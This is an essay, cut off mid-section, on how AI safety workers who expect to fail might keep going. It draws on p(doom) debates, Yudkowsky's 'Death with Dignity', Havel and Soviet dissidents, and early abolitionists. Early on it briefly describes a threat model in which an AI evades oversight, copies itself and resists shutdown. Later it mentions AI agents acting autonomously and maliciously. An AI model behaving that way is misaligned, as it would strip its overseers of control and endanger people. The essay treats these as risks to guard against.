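# Persisting in Apparently Hopeless Causes: What AI Safety Workers Draw from History

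## What counts as a hopeless cause, and why AI safety workers look to the past

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and an AI safety worker is anyone whose work has that aim, whether in research, policy or campaigning. Some of these people think they will probably fail, and they carry on anyway. When they ask themselves why, some turn to history, which has many examples of apparently hopeless causes. A cause counts as apparently hopeless if its own informed supporters thought, at the time, that it was unlikely to succeed within the period that mattered to them. Only some of these causes later succeeded. A discouraged person wants to know how the supporters kept going, and in particular what their sources of meaning were. A source of meaning is anything, apart from a high chance of success, that made continued effort seem worthwhile to them.

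### The fear and the estimates

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad dangers. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical agents, or they could lose control of it. In the second case, an AI system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. The worst outcome of either is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

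Estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom), span almost the full possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the figure at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who puts it at effectively zero. The paper's survey found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low estimates, but it is not evidence for the high ones. Scribner reports intermediate estimates of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

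Surveys suggest that many AI safety workers do not regard their cause as hopeless. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers were asked in 2023 to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. People who lead the work on such risks are more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 of them, all due to attend the same private gathering, estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their median answer was 25%, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The organizers had invited people who already took the risk seriously, and one critic thought the guest list covered perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. Even in this group, the typical respondent thought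 humanity would more likely than not avoid both outcomes.

The public warnings have nonetheless become sharper. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the 10% figure and that stating a number makes a guess seem authoritative. Hinton would presumably agree. The objection matters less for persistence, because the work feels futile to people who believe the odds are poor, whether or not that belief is well founded.

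### Two statements of pessimism

The field's best-known expression of despair is a post known as "Death with Dignity", which Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to work on the alignment problem. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve it, and proposed that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers wondered at first whether the post was an April Fools' joke, but most took it as his real view.

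The post measures dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 1 in 10,000 chance to 2 in 10,000 adds one bit. So does going from 25% to 40%, since the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3. On this scale, a project can achieve something real even when the chance of survival rounds to 0% before and after. Yudkowsky also had a practical purpose, because he thought that people who could not bear poor odds fell into bad habits, such as saying false things for strategic reasons, or assuming some convenient fact about the world and then planning as if it were true.

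Replies were split. One reader said the goal was emotionally the same as giving up, and that he would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival. Another said the post had convinced him that nobody knew what to do, so he had decided to work on alignment himself. A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought the grim attitude protects against losing touch with reality and the defiant one against losing motivation, and advised people to use whichever worked for them. He also said that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky.

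Four years later a more moderate writer asked a similar question in *Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026. The series defines losing as passing the point after which disaster is both likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. The writer, who had helped write an early proposal for company safety policies, begins with what they understood to be the community's plan in 2024. AI companies would promise to halt development if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. This would give researchers time to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but still controllable, and turn that work into technical and political solutions. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one cluster of organizations and that others in the field had been pursuing different ones.

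The second part of *Have we already lost?* gives five reasons for pessimism. The voluntary promises proved weak, and even Anthropic, which had pioneered them, loosened its own. AI progress was so fast that it left less time than the plan required. The more ambitious research programs, including attempts to understand how AI models work internally, had not produced major results. Anthropic had come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so its errors in judgment became the whole community's. Finally, the US administration openly opposed AI safety. Commenters disputed the fourth point, which they found plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion.

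*Have we already lost?* still answers no. Its third part says that almost nobody with power over AI wants to die from it, government institutes and company safety teams still exist, and the US public distrusts the technology. Improvised alignment methods had also kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected, and no model had tried to sabotage a laboratory's work. Some of this is only slightly reassuring. The public's distrust has more to do with jobs and electricity than with extinction, and one reader warned that policies built on it could fail to reduce the larger risk or even increase it. By September, Scribner could also cite recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The strongest argument for "no" is the modest one that another plan is still possible, even though the 2024 plan had gone badly.

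### Four meanings of "hopeless"

Yudkowsky and the April series use the language of defeat for rather different situations. Historical causes differ in the same way, and we need to distinguish at least four meanings of "hopeless."

- Low probability: the dissidents who gathered in Moscow in December 1965 asked the Soviet state to respect its own constitution, which it could have done the next day and almost certainly would not.
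- No known route: AIDS activists in the 1980s demanded an effective treatment that no scientist yet knew how to make.
- Success only after one's death: Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who wrote against the slave trade, died in 1784, 23 years before Britain and the United States passed laws to abolish it.
- Certain defeat: the archivists of the Warsaw Ghetto buried their papers in 1942 and 1943, when they had no realistic prospect of saving the ghetto.

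The distinctions matter because people have different reasons to continue in each situation. If success is merely improbable, the ordinary argument from expected benefit still applies. If nobody knows how to succeed, the work is to look for a way, and people who can't see one often can't know that success is impossible. If the cause will outlast its supporters, it needs successors. The reasons to continue must be wholly independent of the result only if defeat is certain.

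"Death with Dignity" sounds certain of defeat, but its arithmetic assumes a small chance of success. Yudkowsky measures dignity by improvements in the odds, so if the chance were exactly zero, doubling the odds would change nothing and no project could earn any dignity. The reader who concluded that nobody knew what to do had noticed that the post offered no route to success, and sensibly went looking for one. *Have we already lost?* defines losing by who is in control. As a commenter pointed out, governments or companies might still steer events after the AI safety community no longer can, so the community's loss of influence would not necessarily mean that humanity had lost its future.

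### Hope and effort

People react differently to low odds. In a LessWrong post called "Fighting without hope", Akash distinguishes epistemic hope, the belief that success is reasonably likely, from emotional hope, the felt energy to try. A person can have either without the other, and effort is separate from both.

Akash explains this with three invented characters, all of whom work hard. Alice thinks her plan has an 80% chance of working and feels good about it. Bob gives his plan less than 10% but is proud of taking on a hard problem. Carol gives her plan the same poor odds as Bob and feels terrible. She is frustrated with herself, her colleagues and perhaps her whole civilization. Akash suggests that she may find the effort dignified, want to impress her friends, have something to protect, or simply have the habit of trying, but he does not settle on a reason. Carol illustrates that people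 can keep working, at least for a while, without expecting to succeed or feeling good about the attempt. Akash offers no evidence about how long real people can keep working this way.

A believer in expected value has a ready answer for Carol. Suppose that her career reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that 8 billion people are alive:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

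On average, then, her career saves 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. Few doctors could hope to save as many. The number is the same whether humanity's chance of survival rises from 51% to 51.0001% or from 5% to 5.0001%. One reply to Akash used those figures to argue that work makes more of a difference when the odds are low, but that is true only in proportion. Low odds can also make a given improvement harder to achieve. One bit of Yudkowsky's dignity raises the chance of survival by 15 percentage points if it starts at 25%, but by only a hundredth of a point if it starts at 1 in 10,000. By the same calculation, even that hundredth of a point saves 800,000 lives on average.

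The calculation's weak point is the one-in-a-million chance, which nobody can measure. If Carol's work is equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero. Even if she accepts the figure, it may do nothing for her mood. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to large numbers, a failing that psychologists call scope insensitivity, so 8,000 lives do not feel much different from 800. In 999,999 cases out of a million, her career does not affect whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case she is unlikely to learn that it did. She can use the calculation to choose a job, but it will help her much less when she feels discouraged two years later.

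Akash's readers suggested ways around this. One recommended ranking the options, choosing the best and then ignoring the probability until major news arrives. Another observed that most soldiers fight for the others in their squad rather than for a distant goal. A third appealed to tragic heroism, the older kind in which the hero gets up again and still loses. He justified it on grounds of humility, because people can talk themselves into despair, and stubborn commitment allows time for new information or a better strategy to turn up. This is a good reason, but it restores some epistemic hope, since the extra time is worthwhile only if something useful might turn up.

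### Appeals to history

Akash's list of things that help includes one historical figure, Irena Sendler, a Polish social worker who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw Ghetto. A reader suggested the anarchists, who he said have had no hope since 1936 and have never stopped fighting. Similar appeals recur throughout the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering of songs and readings popular in the same circles.

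The most direct request for historical examples appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The part of the movement most concerned with the long-term future had lost about three quarters of its resources in 2022, someone the person asking had thought close to the movement had done great harm, his own research had suffered setbacks, and he had a general "sense of doom". He wanted to know how "historical moral heroes" had dealt with adversity and moral compromise. He named two groups he regarded as intellectual ancestors, the English utilitarians and the Mohists of ancient China, who defended small states that larger ones conquered anyway.

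One answer discussed the utilitarians in detail. When Jeremy Bentham's plan for a more humane prison failed, he moved on to other reforms, such as ending corporal punishment in schools. When the radical group in Parliament around John Stuart Mill broke up in the early 1840s, Mill used the time to finish *A System of Logic*, a book he had put off for more than a decade. The same answer stressed companionship. Mill had Harriet Taylor, and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick went to his friends in a Cambridge discussion club whenever he had a crisis.

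Another respondent thought the early utilitarians had led fairly comfortable lives, and that better models were Frederick Douglass, who spent 20 years enslaved, and Nelson Mandela, who spent 27 in prison. Effective altruism, by comparison, had gone from two billionaire backers to one and had met very little political resistance. He allowed that managing the risk from AI might be harder than any challenge civilization had faced before. He also suspected that many moral figures had been too unpopular or unsuccessful to have a Wikipedia page.

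These answers are humane and probably useful, but they mostly concern something other than hopelessness, so even an admirable example may not fit the situation of the person it comforts. Bentham suffered a setback, but he had other reforms to turn to. Mandela's imprisonment is evidence of how much a person can endure, but not of how likely they are to win.

A source of meaning carries over when the conditions it depended on in the historical case also hold for AI safety work. Mill's retreat into his book, for example, depended on there being readers when he finished it and political causes to return to. An AI safety worker who expects an existential catastrophe within ten years cannot count on either, while one who expects to have forty years perhaps can.

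## Soviet-bloc dissidents and acting without expecting to win

Mill's book needed readers to have any effect, but a person who refuses to repeat a lie has fully refused, whatever happens next. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of the communist governments of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, whom Western journalists called dissidents, relied heavily on such acts. Few Soviet dissidents could even imagine their government falling.

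### The Red Square protest

On 25 August 1968, days after Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its government's reforms, a small group sat down in Red Square in Moscow at noon and unrolled banners. One read "For your freedom and for ours." The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya had brought her three-month-old son. She described the protest in a letter to foreign newspapers, which the dissidents' underground bulletin reprinted as *Red Square at Noon* (Chronicle of Current Events, 1968). The letter names six others: the linguist Konstantin Babitsky, the philologist Larisa Bogoraz, the poet Vadim Delaunay, the worker Vladimir Dremlyuga, the art specialist Victor Fainberg and the physicist Pavel Litvinov. Historians now count eight protesters. Almost at once, plainclothes officers of the KGB, the Soviet security police, tore the banners away, knocked out some of Fainberg's teeth and began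 forcing people into cars.

Mark Kramer writes in the Wilson Center's *The August 1968 Red Square Protest and Its Legacy* (2018) that all eight protesters knew the KGB would break up the protest by force and arrest them. They also did not expect to change Soviet policy or public opinion, according to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books. Gorbanevskaya had a more limited aim, which did not require persuading anybody. The government had declared that its citizens unanimously supported the invasion, and she reasoned that if even one person disapproved, the approval was no longer unanimous.

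At the trial in October, one defendant told the court, "For ten minutes I was a citizen." Another said that five minutes of freedom outweighed years in prison. Bogoraz said that for her, keeping silent would have meant lying. She said protest was the only decision possible for her, though she did not claim it was the only correct one.

*Red Square demonstrators on trial* (Chronicle of Current Events, 1968) records the sentences. Dremlyuga got three years in a labour camp and Delaunay two years and ten months. The court exiled Litvinov for five years, Bogoraz for four and Babitsky for three. Fainberg spent the next five years in psychiatric hospitals. Doctors declared Gorbanevskaya of unsound mind, and the authorities left her free until late 1969. They then arrested her again and later committed her to a psychiatric prison.

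The Soviet press did not mention the protest. Kramer says that almost no Soviet citizens knew of it, and that even some dissidents had not heard of it. But *The Times* and *The New York Times* published Gorbanevskaya's letter on 29 August. A week later KGB head Andropov, interior minister Shcholokov and senior prosecutor Malyarov sent the Party leadership a secret memorandum, *25 August Red Square demonstrators* (1968), about what they called the group's hostile activities.

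### The toast and the people who drank to it

Dissidents had an ironic toast, "to the success of our hopeless cause." By one account, which David-Fox (2025) repeats in *Chain Reactions*, the poet Naum Korzhavin introduced it to their circles in the early 1970s. It may be older, since Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* in the London Review of Books (2024), notes that an émigré organization was apparently fond of it in the 1950s. The émigrés wanted to overthrow the Soviet Union, while the people around Moscow's kitchen tables were never quite sure what their cause was.

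Fitzpatrick was reviewing the standard history of the movement, by Benjamin Nathans of the University of Pennsylvania, who took the book's title from the toast. In an interview with the Sakharov Foundation, *A new book "To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause"*, Nathans said the dissidents were trying to avoid both what they called "dogmatic pessimism" and "pathological optimism." One of them, the physicist Yuri Orlov, refused to drink the toast, saying he would have found other ways to spend his time if he had thought the cause hopeless.

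Nathans told The Moscow Times, in *Benjamin Nathans' 'To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause' Shortlisted*, that the core of the Soviet dissident movement was probably no larger than 1,000 to 2,000 activists, in a population of 250 million. Edele (2025), in *Moscow's rights-defenders*, uses figures from Nathans's book to compare the Moscow dissidents with other Soviet groups. Perhaps 1,000 people in all signed the Moscow dissidents' letters, and one Muscovite recalled never getting more than three or four hundred signatures on any letter. Lithuanian Catholics collected 17,054 signatures for a single petition in 1972, and the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland, collected 120,000 in 1966.

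### Five ideas about what to do

The dissidents and their counterparts in Czechoslovakia and Poland had several distinct ideas, which relied on results to very different degrees.

Alexander Volpin, a mathematician whose irreverent poems had already put him in prison and in a psychiatric hospital, devised the Moscow movement's main tactic. The Soviet constitution promised freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and Volpin proposed that citizens take these promises literally and demand that the state keep them. The Eurasian Knot's *The World of Soviet Dissidents* calls this strategy "civil obedience." Young people in Moscow had tried something similar in the early 1960s, holding the authorities to the principles of Marx and Lenin, according to Literary Hub's *From Leninism to Legalism*. Volpin appealed instead to the law, which was more precise. Officials punished people for asking them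 to obey the law, even though doing so showed that they did not obey it. In Popp's interview *And Yet, They Persisted*, Nathans says that the strategy "failed over and over again" and that none of the open letters ever received a written reply.

Volpin wanted the state to behave differently, but the writer Andrei Amalrik was more interested in what happened to the citizen. He wrote that the dissidents' stroke of genius was that "in an unfree country, they began to conduct themselves like free people." Signing a petition might not change the country, but it could free the signer from the habit of thinking one thing and saying another. Amalrik himself disliked collective action so much that he would not sign petitions. He also accused Russia's educated class of a "cult of its own impotence," and he had a point, since believing that nothing can be done gives people an excuse not to act.

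Václav Havel (1978), a Czech playwright who later became his country's president, explained in *The Power of the Powerless* why such small acts might matter politically. He asks us to imagine a greengrocer who puts a sign in his shop window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer has probably never thought about the workers of the world. He displays the sign because head office delivered it with the vegetables, everyone else displays one, and refusing could mean trouble. He is really telling his superiors that he is obedient and wants to be left alone. He would be ashamed to put that on a sign, and the slogan lets him convey it without embarrassment.

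Nobody reads the sign. A woman who stops at the shop will notice whether it has tomatoes, and she may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier. But people see from all the signs together what everyone else is doing, so each person who complies puts pressure on the others. Havel calls this living within a lie, and it only requires people to behave as though they believed the lie.

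One day the greengrocer takes down the sign, stops voting in sham elections and starts saying what he thinks at meetings. Havel calls this living within the truth, or living in truth, which means refusing to take part in public lies, whatever the refusal achieves. *The Power of the Powerless* describes what happens to him next. He loses his post as manager and is moved to the warehouse for less pay. He loses his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Havel thinks the authorities have to punish him, because a system that depends on everyone's pretence is at risk from anyone who stops pretending. The greengrocer's potential allies are the many people who comply against their own inclinations, a condition close to what Timur Kuran later called preference falsification.

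Living in truth therefore restores the greengrocer's dignity at once, but its political value is uncertain. Havel describes it in political terms as an all-or-nothing gamble and says nobody can predict whether or when it will succeed. He finds it hard to imagine a reasonable person taking that gamble merely in the hope of a later reward.

Havel had in mind the 1976 trial in Czechoslovakia of some young musicians associated with the rock group the Plastic People of the Universe. They had no political history and simply wanted to play the music they liked. The trial brought together groups that had previously kept apart, which led to Charter 77, a community of citizens who called on the government to respect human rights. Havel admitted that a contest between a thousand signatories and the state looked hopeless by the usual political measures. He thought the philosopher Jan Patočka had best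 explained why the signatories acted when he wrote, shortly before his death, that some things are worth suffering for.

Havel's greengrocer mostly stops doing things. In *The Parallel 'Polis'* (English edition 1991), the Catholic philosopher and mathematician Václav Benda asked what the Charter's supporters should do next. The essay first circulated in May 1978 as samizdat, banned texts that people copied and passed on by hand. Benda thought it was shrewd to take the authorities at their word, but not enough. He proposed that people build a parallel polis, a community with its own teaching, scholarship, culture, news and even trade, in which they could live partly outside the official institutions. An unofficial seminar is worthwhile for those who attend it even if the regime lasts another century.

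In Poland, Adam Michnik was much less willing to do without results. He thought the opposition should tell society how to act rather than tell the rulers how to reform. In *A New Evolutionism*, Michnik (1976) placed his hopes in industrial workers, who had already forced several concessions from the government. He expected slow change, with sacrifices and possibly casualties, and admitted he could not say when workers would create their own lasting institutions or what form these would take. Until they did, he conceded, his programme was little more than "a creation of a mind in search of hope." Meanwhile, according to the reference article *Michnik, Adam (b. 1946)*, he urged people to behave as though they lived in a free country, much as Amalrik had described. The independent trade union Solidarity was formed four years after Michnik's essay.

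### Havel on hope and optimism

Havel (1986) gave the best-known account of the dissidents' attitude in *Disturbing the Peace*. He distinguished optimism, the conviction that something will turn out well, from hope, "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out." A person with this kind of hope can work for something because it is good, and "not just because it stands a chance to succeed." In another version of the passage, in *Never Hope Against Hope*, he calls hope a state of mind and not a state of the world.

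Havel's hope is a judgment that the work is worth doing, and he believed that the energy to do it would follow. It differs from both kinds of hope that Akash distinguished, since it includes no forecast, as epistemic hope does, and is not quite emotional hope either. Akash's Carol, who works hard while expecting to fail and feeling terrible, may well have hope in Havel's sense.

Havel's word "just" leaves room for results among a person's reasons, and the version in *Never Hope Against Hope* mentions an ability "to work for something to succeed." He also believed that the deepest hope comes from "elsewhere," as he wrote in *Disturbing the Peace*, and a reader with no sense of such a source has to find the certainty some other way. That certainty can also be mistaken, since people have felt sure that all sorts of foolish projects made sense.

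### The daily work

Public protests were rare and too brief to sustain anyone. Most of the time, being a dissident meant paperwork, visits and long conversations in kitchens.

Much of the paperwork went into the Chronicle of Current Events, the bulletin that printed Gorbanevskaya's letter. Its contributors spent hours gathering reports of searches, arrests and trials, sorting them and typing them up with carbon copies. They took the method from the Crimean Tatars, whose newsletters had spread through networks of people who each typed further copies. Western correspondents passed dissident texts abroad, and foreign radio stations broadcast them back to Soviet listeners, sometimes within days. The KGB stopped the Chronicle for a time in the early 1970s, but publication resumed.

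The Chronicle's report on the Red Square trial illustrates the work. The charges included disturbing public order, and the prosecution needed evidence that the protest had disrupted traffic. According to the Chronicle, a traffic policeman's report of 25 August mentioned no disruption, but after the KGB summoned him, he submitted a new report on 3 September that did. Another prosecution witness said he had entered the square from a department store, but 25 August was a Sunday, when the store was closed. The defendants lost, but the Chronicle's readers could see how the prosecution had built its case.

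Dissidents also helped prisoners' families, many of which had lost their main earner, and at least once gave a New Year's party for the prisoners' children. Vladimir Albrekht, a mathematics teacher, wrote comic manuals on how to behave under interrogation. He recommended asking the interrogator to write down every question, which gained time and discouraged improper questions. In Poland, Michnik and others founded the Workers' Defence Committee in 1976 to help people the police had detained after a wave of strikes.

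People could finish these tasks whether or not the government ever changed. A typist could complete an issue, and a family could get through the winter. Such work probably kept more people going than philosophy did, though the two could support each other. The Solidarity activist Zbigniew Bujak recalled that in 1979 he and his friends at the Ursus tractor factory saw no results from their efforts, and their fellow workers thought they were crazy. Then Havel's essay reached them and gave them a reason to go on. Within about a year they were leading a mass movement. Bujak told this story after Solidarity's victories, and we can't know how long the essay would have sustained them if they had won nothing.

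The dissidents' way of life was also hard on other people. A 1972 portrait of the Moscow circle, which Edele quotes from Nathans, describes men who had lost their jobs over letters or samizdat and women who mostly still went to work. One dissident's former wife called such people "disturbers of the peace."

### The argument, and two objections to it

Havel, Bogoraz and Gorbanevskaya did not lay out their reasoning as a philosopher might, but it comes to roughly this:

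1. The state claims that everyone agrees with it, and it treats silence as agreement.
2. Anyone who stays silent therefore helps to tell a lie, and in this case the lie supports a serious wrong.
3. People have a strong reason not to do that, whether or not their refusal stops the wrong.
4. Refusing is within each person's power, even if its consequences are not.
5. The cost of refusing, to the person and to others, is not so great that it outweighs this reason.

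It follows that refusing is worthwhile even if nothing else changes. The first premise was plausible in Moscow in 1968, but it is false in many other places. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will reject the third. The dissidents' families had most cause to question the fifth. Gorbanevskaya had two small children when she went to Red Square, and decent people could have weighed that differently. The argument justifies refusing to lie, but not ten years of typing the Chronicle, unless the typing itself does some good.

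One objection is that the dissidents did hope for results. Patrick Worsnip, replying to Fitzpatrick in the London Review of Books, wrote that they thought it futile to engage in Soviet politics and kept to human rights because "some modest results might be achievable" there. Orlov's refusal of the toast supports him, as does Volpin's demand, which the state could have met at any time. Gorbanevskaya hoped that people in Czechoslovakia would hear of the protest. She wrote that she and her friends drew strength from believing that Czechs and Slovaks would think of them as well as of the occupiers. Nathans observes that movements need occasional successes. This evidence counts strongly against the idea that people can persist for years only because they think the act is worthwhile. It does not refute the argument itself, because people can want results from something that would be worth doing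 without them.

The other objection is that moral purity can excuse ineffectiveness, since someone who considers an act good whatever it achieves has less reason to ask whether something else would achieve more. The Moscow dissidents are open to this charge. They never built a political organization, and Fitzpatrick finds them strikingly uninterested in ordinary people's views. She had spent time in Moscow with the circle around the reformist journal *Novy Mir*, whose editors thought the dissidents' irresponsibility discredited everyone working for reform within the system. According to the Sakharov Foundation interview, many dissidents considered any government work morally compromising. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the most eminent of them, won a seat in a new parliament in 1989, many criticized him for running. Havel and the Solidarity leader Lech Wałęsa, by contrast, became presidents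 with broad support from other dissidents.

*Neither Angel Nor Maggot* (Cherniss, 2010) discusses Michnik's ethics of resistance and compromise. Its title alludes to an essay in which Michnik objected to sorting people under communism into the pure and the cowardly. Pragmatists also have excuses, and Vladimir Bukovsky, who spent years in Soviet prisons, collected the reasons people gave for staying quiet: one person can do nothing, someone else would do it anyway, open protest only helps the authorities. Each of these is sometimes true, so people cannot judge their own motives just by asking whether their reasons are good, and asking what would change their minds is more useful.

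### Did they weaken the regime?

The KGB had nearly destroyed the movement by about 1982. Later in the decade Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, took up two of its favourite themes, openness and democratization. In December 1989 his government condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Historians disagree about how much credit the dissidents deserve.

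Nathans told Popp that the dissidents helped drain the Soviet state of legitimacy by showing repeatedly that it would not obey its own laws. He thinks this helped speed up the collapse but was probably not the main cause, and that the failing economy did more. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the movement had left traces in people's minds. Nathans also reports that the movement had an unwanted effect in the short run. The trials made the state look bad, so the KGB turned to punishments outside the courts, and the state became less law-abiding.

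The American Conservative's *When Soviet Dissidents Disappoint* argues that nothing the dissidents did brought the end of the Soviet empire closer "by a single day." On this view, the economy destroyed the Soviet Union, and the dissidents were an isolated elite with little to say about economics. Nearly half the signatories of one 1968 petition worked in higher education.

Fitzpatrick was also long a sceptic, and in the 1960s she found the dissidents an annoying distraction. She now reluctantly concedes that they mattered, and even suggests that Nathans is too modest. She thinks that samizdat and foreign broadcasts turned educated people away from the Soviet system, and that publicity for the grievances of Lithuanians, Ukrainians and others helped lead to the country's break-up along national lines. She also thinks the dissidents damaged détente, the attempt to reduce tension between the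 superpowers. This last claim has the best evidence, because the Soviet ambassador in Washington said much the same.

It is hard to believe, then, that the dissidents had no effect, but no one can check a claim about single days. The longer-term results were mixed. David-Fox calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory, partly because the dissidents had paid so little attention to building institutions, and an illiberal Russia followed. A 2013 poll found that fewer than one in five Russians recognized any of their names. People who repeat the toast today know that communism fell, but those who first made it did not know that it would, so the argument for refusing to lie has to hold without that knowledge.

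### What carries over

Nathans has drawn lessons from the dissidents for problems such as climate change and inequality. AI safety writers do not seem to have made much use of the dissidents' example, but one part of it carries over easily. Anyone can tell the truth about the risks as they see them, including how poor they think the odds are, without needing victory or even a long future. An AI safety worker who expects an existential catastrophe within ten years has as much reason to be honest as one who does not. Havel would have recognized the temptation that worried Yudkowsky in "Death with Dignity," which was to say false things for strategic reasons.

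The political side of Havel's case applies less well to AI safety. No government makes its citizens declare that AI is safe, and even the chief executive of Anthropic talks openly about the danger, so saying publicly that AI might kill everyone does not break a general silence. Most people also suffer far less for speaking out than Bogoraz did.

Refusal is harder to apply, because AI safety workers disagree about what they ought to refuse. The clearest example is whether to work at a leading AI company. Some think taking such a job is like putting the sign in the window, because a respected safety researcher lends credibility to a race that the researcher believes could end in disaster. Others reply that the companies will build the systems anyway, so it is better to have people there who care about the danger. The editors of *Novy Mir* made a similar case for working within the Soviet system,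 and Sakharov's critics took the opposite view when he ran for parliament.

Havel's idea of living in truth gives researchers only a partial test for whether to stay at an AI company. Those who can say publicly what they believe about the company's work are not living within a lie, while those whose jobs depend on their silence may be. But researchers who speak freely could still be helping to build something catastrophic, and those who resign could be leaving the work to less careful people. To decide whether to stay, they also have to estimate what their work will lead to.

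## Abolitionists and work that outlasts the worker

People who try to estimate the effects of their work may have to look past their own deaths, as the early opponents of slavery almost had to. Adam Smith predicted in 1763 that the human hunger for power and profit would never allow widespread abolition, according to British Heritage's *William Wilberforce*. Slavery ended in most of the British Empire in 1838 and in the United States in 1865, but few of the people who started the campaigns saw them finish. This might be called inherited work, a task that a person takes over unfinished from someone else and expects to hand on unfinished.

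### Three Philadelphia Quakers

The Quakers, a Protestant group, later led the campaign against slavery, but in the early 1730s most Quakers in Philadelphia owned slaves. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* (2017) describes two men who objected. Ralph Sandiford published an attack on slavery against the wishes of the Quaker leaders and moved to a log cabin outside the city, partly to escape his enemies. He died there in 1733, aged 40, in great distress. Benjamin Lay, a former sailor just over four feet tall who had recently arrived from England, visited him regularly during his last year. Lay blamed the leaders for Sandiford's distress and took up his cause.

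Lay had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. One winter Sunday he stood outside a Philadelphia meetinghouse with a bare leg in the snow. When people worried about his health, he asked why they felt nothing for the slaves in their fields, who went half clad all winter. In 1738 Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book, which demanded that Quakers expel slave owners. That September, at the Quakers' largest annual gathering, Lay ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice and spattered the slave owners with the juice. Two English congregations had already expelled him. The Philadelphia leaders now declared that he was no Quaker, and his local meeting expelled him too.

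Lay went on attending worship and arguing about slavery. He lived in a cave, grew his own food, made his own clothes and boycotted everything that slaves produced. Like the refusal of Havel's greengrocer, this part of his life did not need to produce a result. Then in 1758 a visitor told him that the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the assembly that governed the region's Quakers, had decided to discipline and eventually expel members who traded in slaves. Lay thanked God and said, "I can now die in peace." He died a few months later, aged 77, and the Quakers buried him without recording him as a member. They did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

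Nobody can say how much Lay contributed to the 1758 decision. Younger Quakers were already turning against slavery in the 1730s, and Quakers in the World's *Benjamin Lay* contrasts his tactics with those of John Woolman, who preferred to reason quietly with owners. Lay does not seem to have needed the credit. He had demanded far more than the Yearly Meeting granted, but he could die in peace because other people had started to do the work.

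Anthony Benezet, a schoolteacher who taught Black pupils, campaigned against slavery mainly by post. He wrote pamphlets that combined travellers' reports from Africa with moral arguments, and sent them to anyone on either side of the Atlantic who might be useful. In 1785, the year after Benezet died, a Cambridge student named Thomas Clarkson was writing a Latin essay only to win a prize. He had no previous interest in slavery, and he found most of the material he needed in one of Benezet's books.

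*Against All Odds* (Mother Jones, 2004) recounts a similar history for the essay topic. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, a former slave living in England, read in a newspaper that the crew of the slave ship *Zong* had thrown more than a hundred captives into the sea and that the owners had claimed on their insurance. He took the news to Granville Sharp, a known opponent of slavery. Sharp tried and failed to have the owners prosecuted for murder, but he wrote furious letters about the case to everyone he could think of. One apparently reached the clergyman who later chose the subject for the Cambridge prize. Clarkson won the prize, could not stop thinking about what he had read, and gave up a promising career in the church.

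Benezet never heard of Clarkson, and Sharp could not have known that his failed prosecution would recruit Clarkson, the movement's best organizer. People whose work seems to have achieved nothing can take some comfort from this, though many other pamphlets must have gone unread.

### Eleven failures in fifteen years

On 22 May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to abolish the slave trade. They left slavery itself alone, partly because the trade seemed an easier target. Slaves died in such numbers on the Caribbean sugar plantations that, without new captives from Africa, the enslaved population would have shrunk by up to 3% a year. The committee therefore expected slavery to die out eventually if Britain stopped the ships.

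Clarkson was the movement's only full-time organizer. His book *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* describes a journey he made in 1788 to find witnesses for an official inquiry. People became frightened when he took out his pen, so he memorized his 145 questions and wrote down the answers afterwards. He travelled more than 1,600 miles and talked to 47 people with useful evidence, nine of whom agreed to testify.

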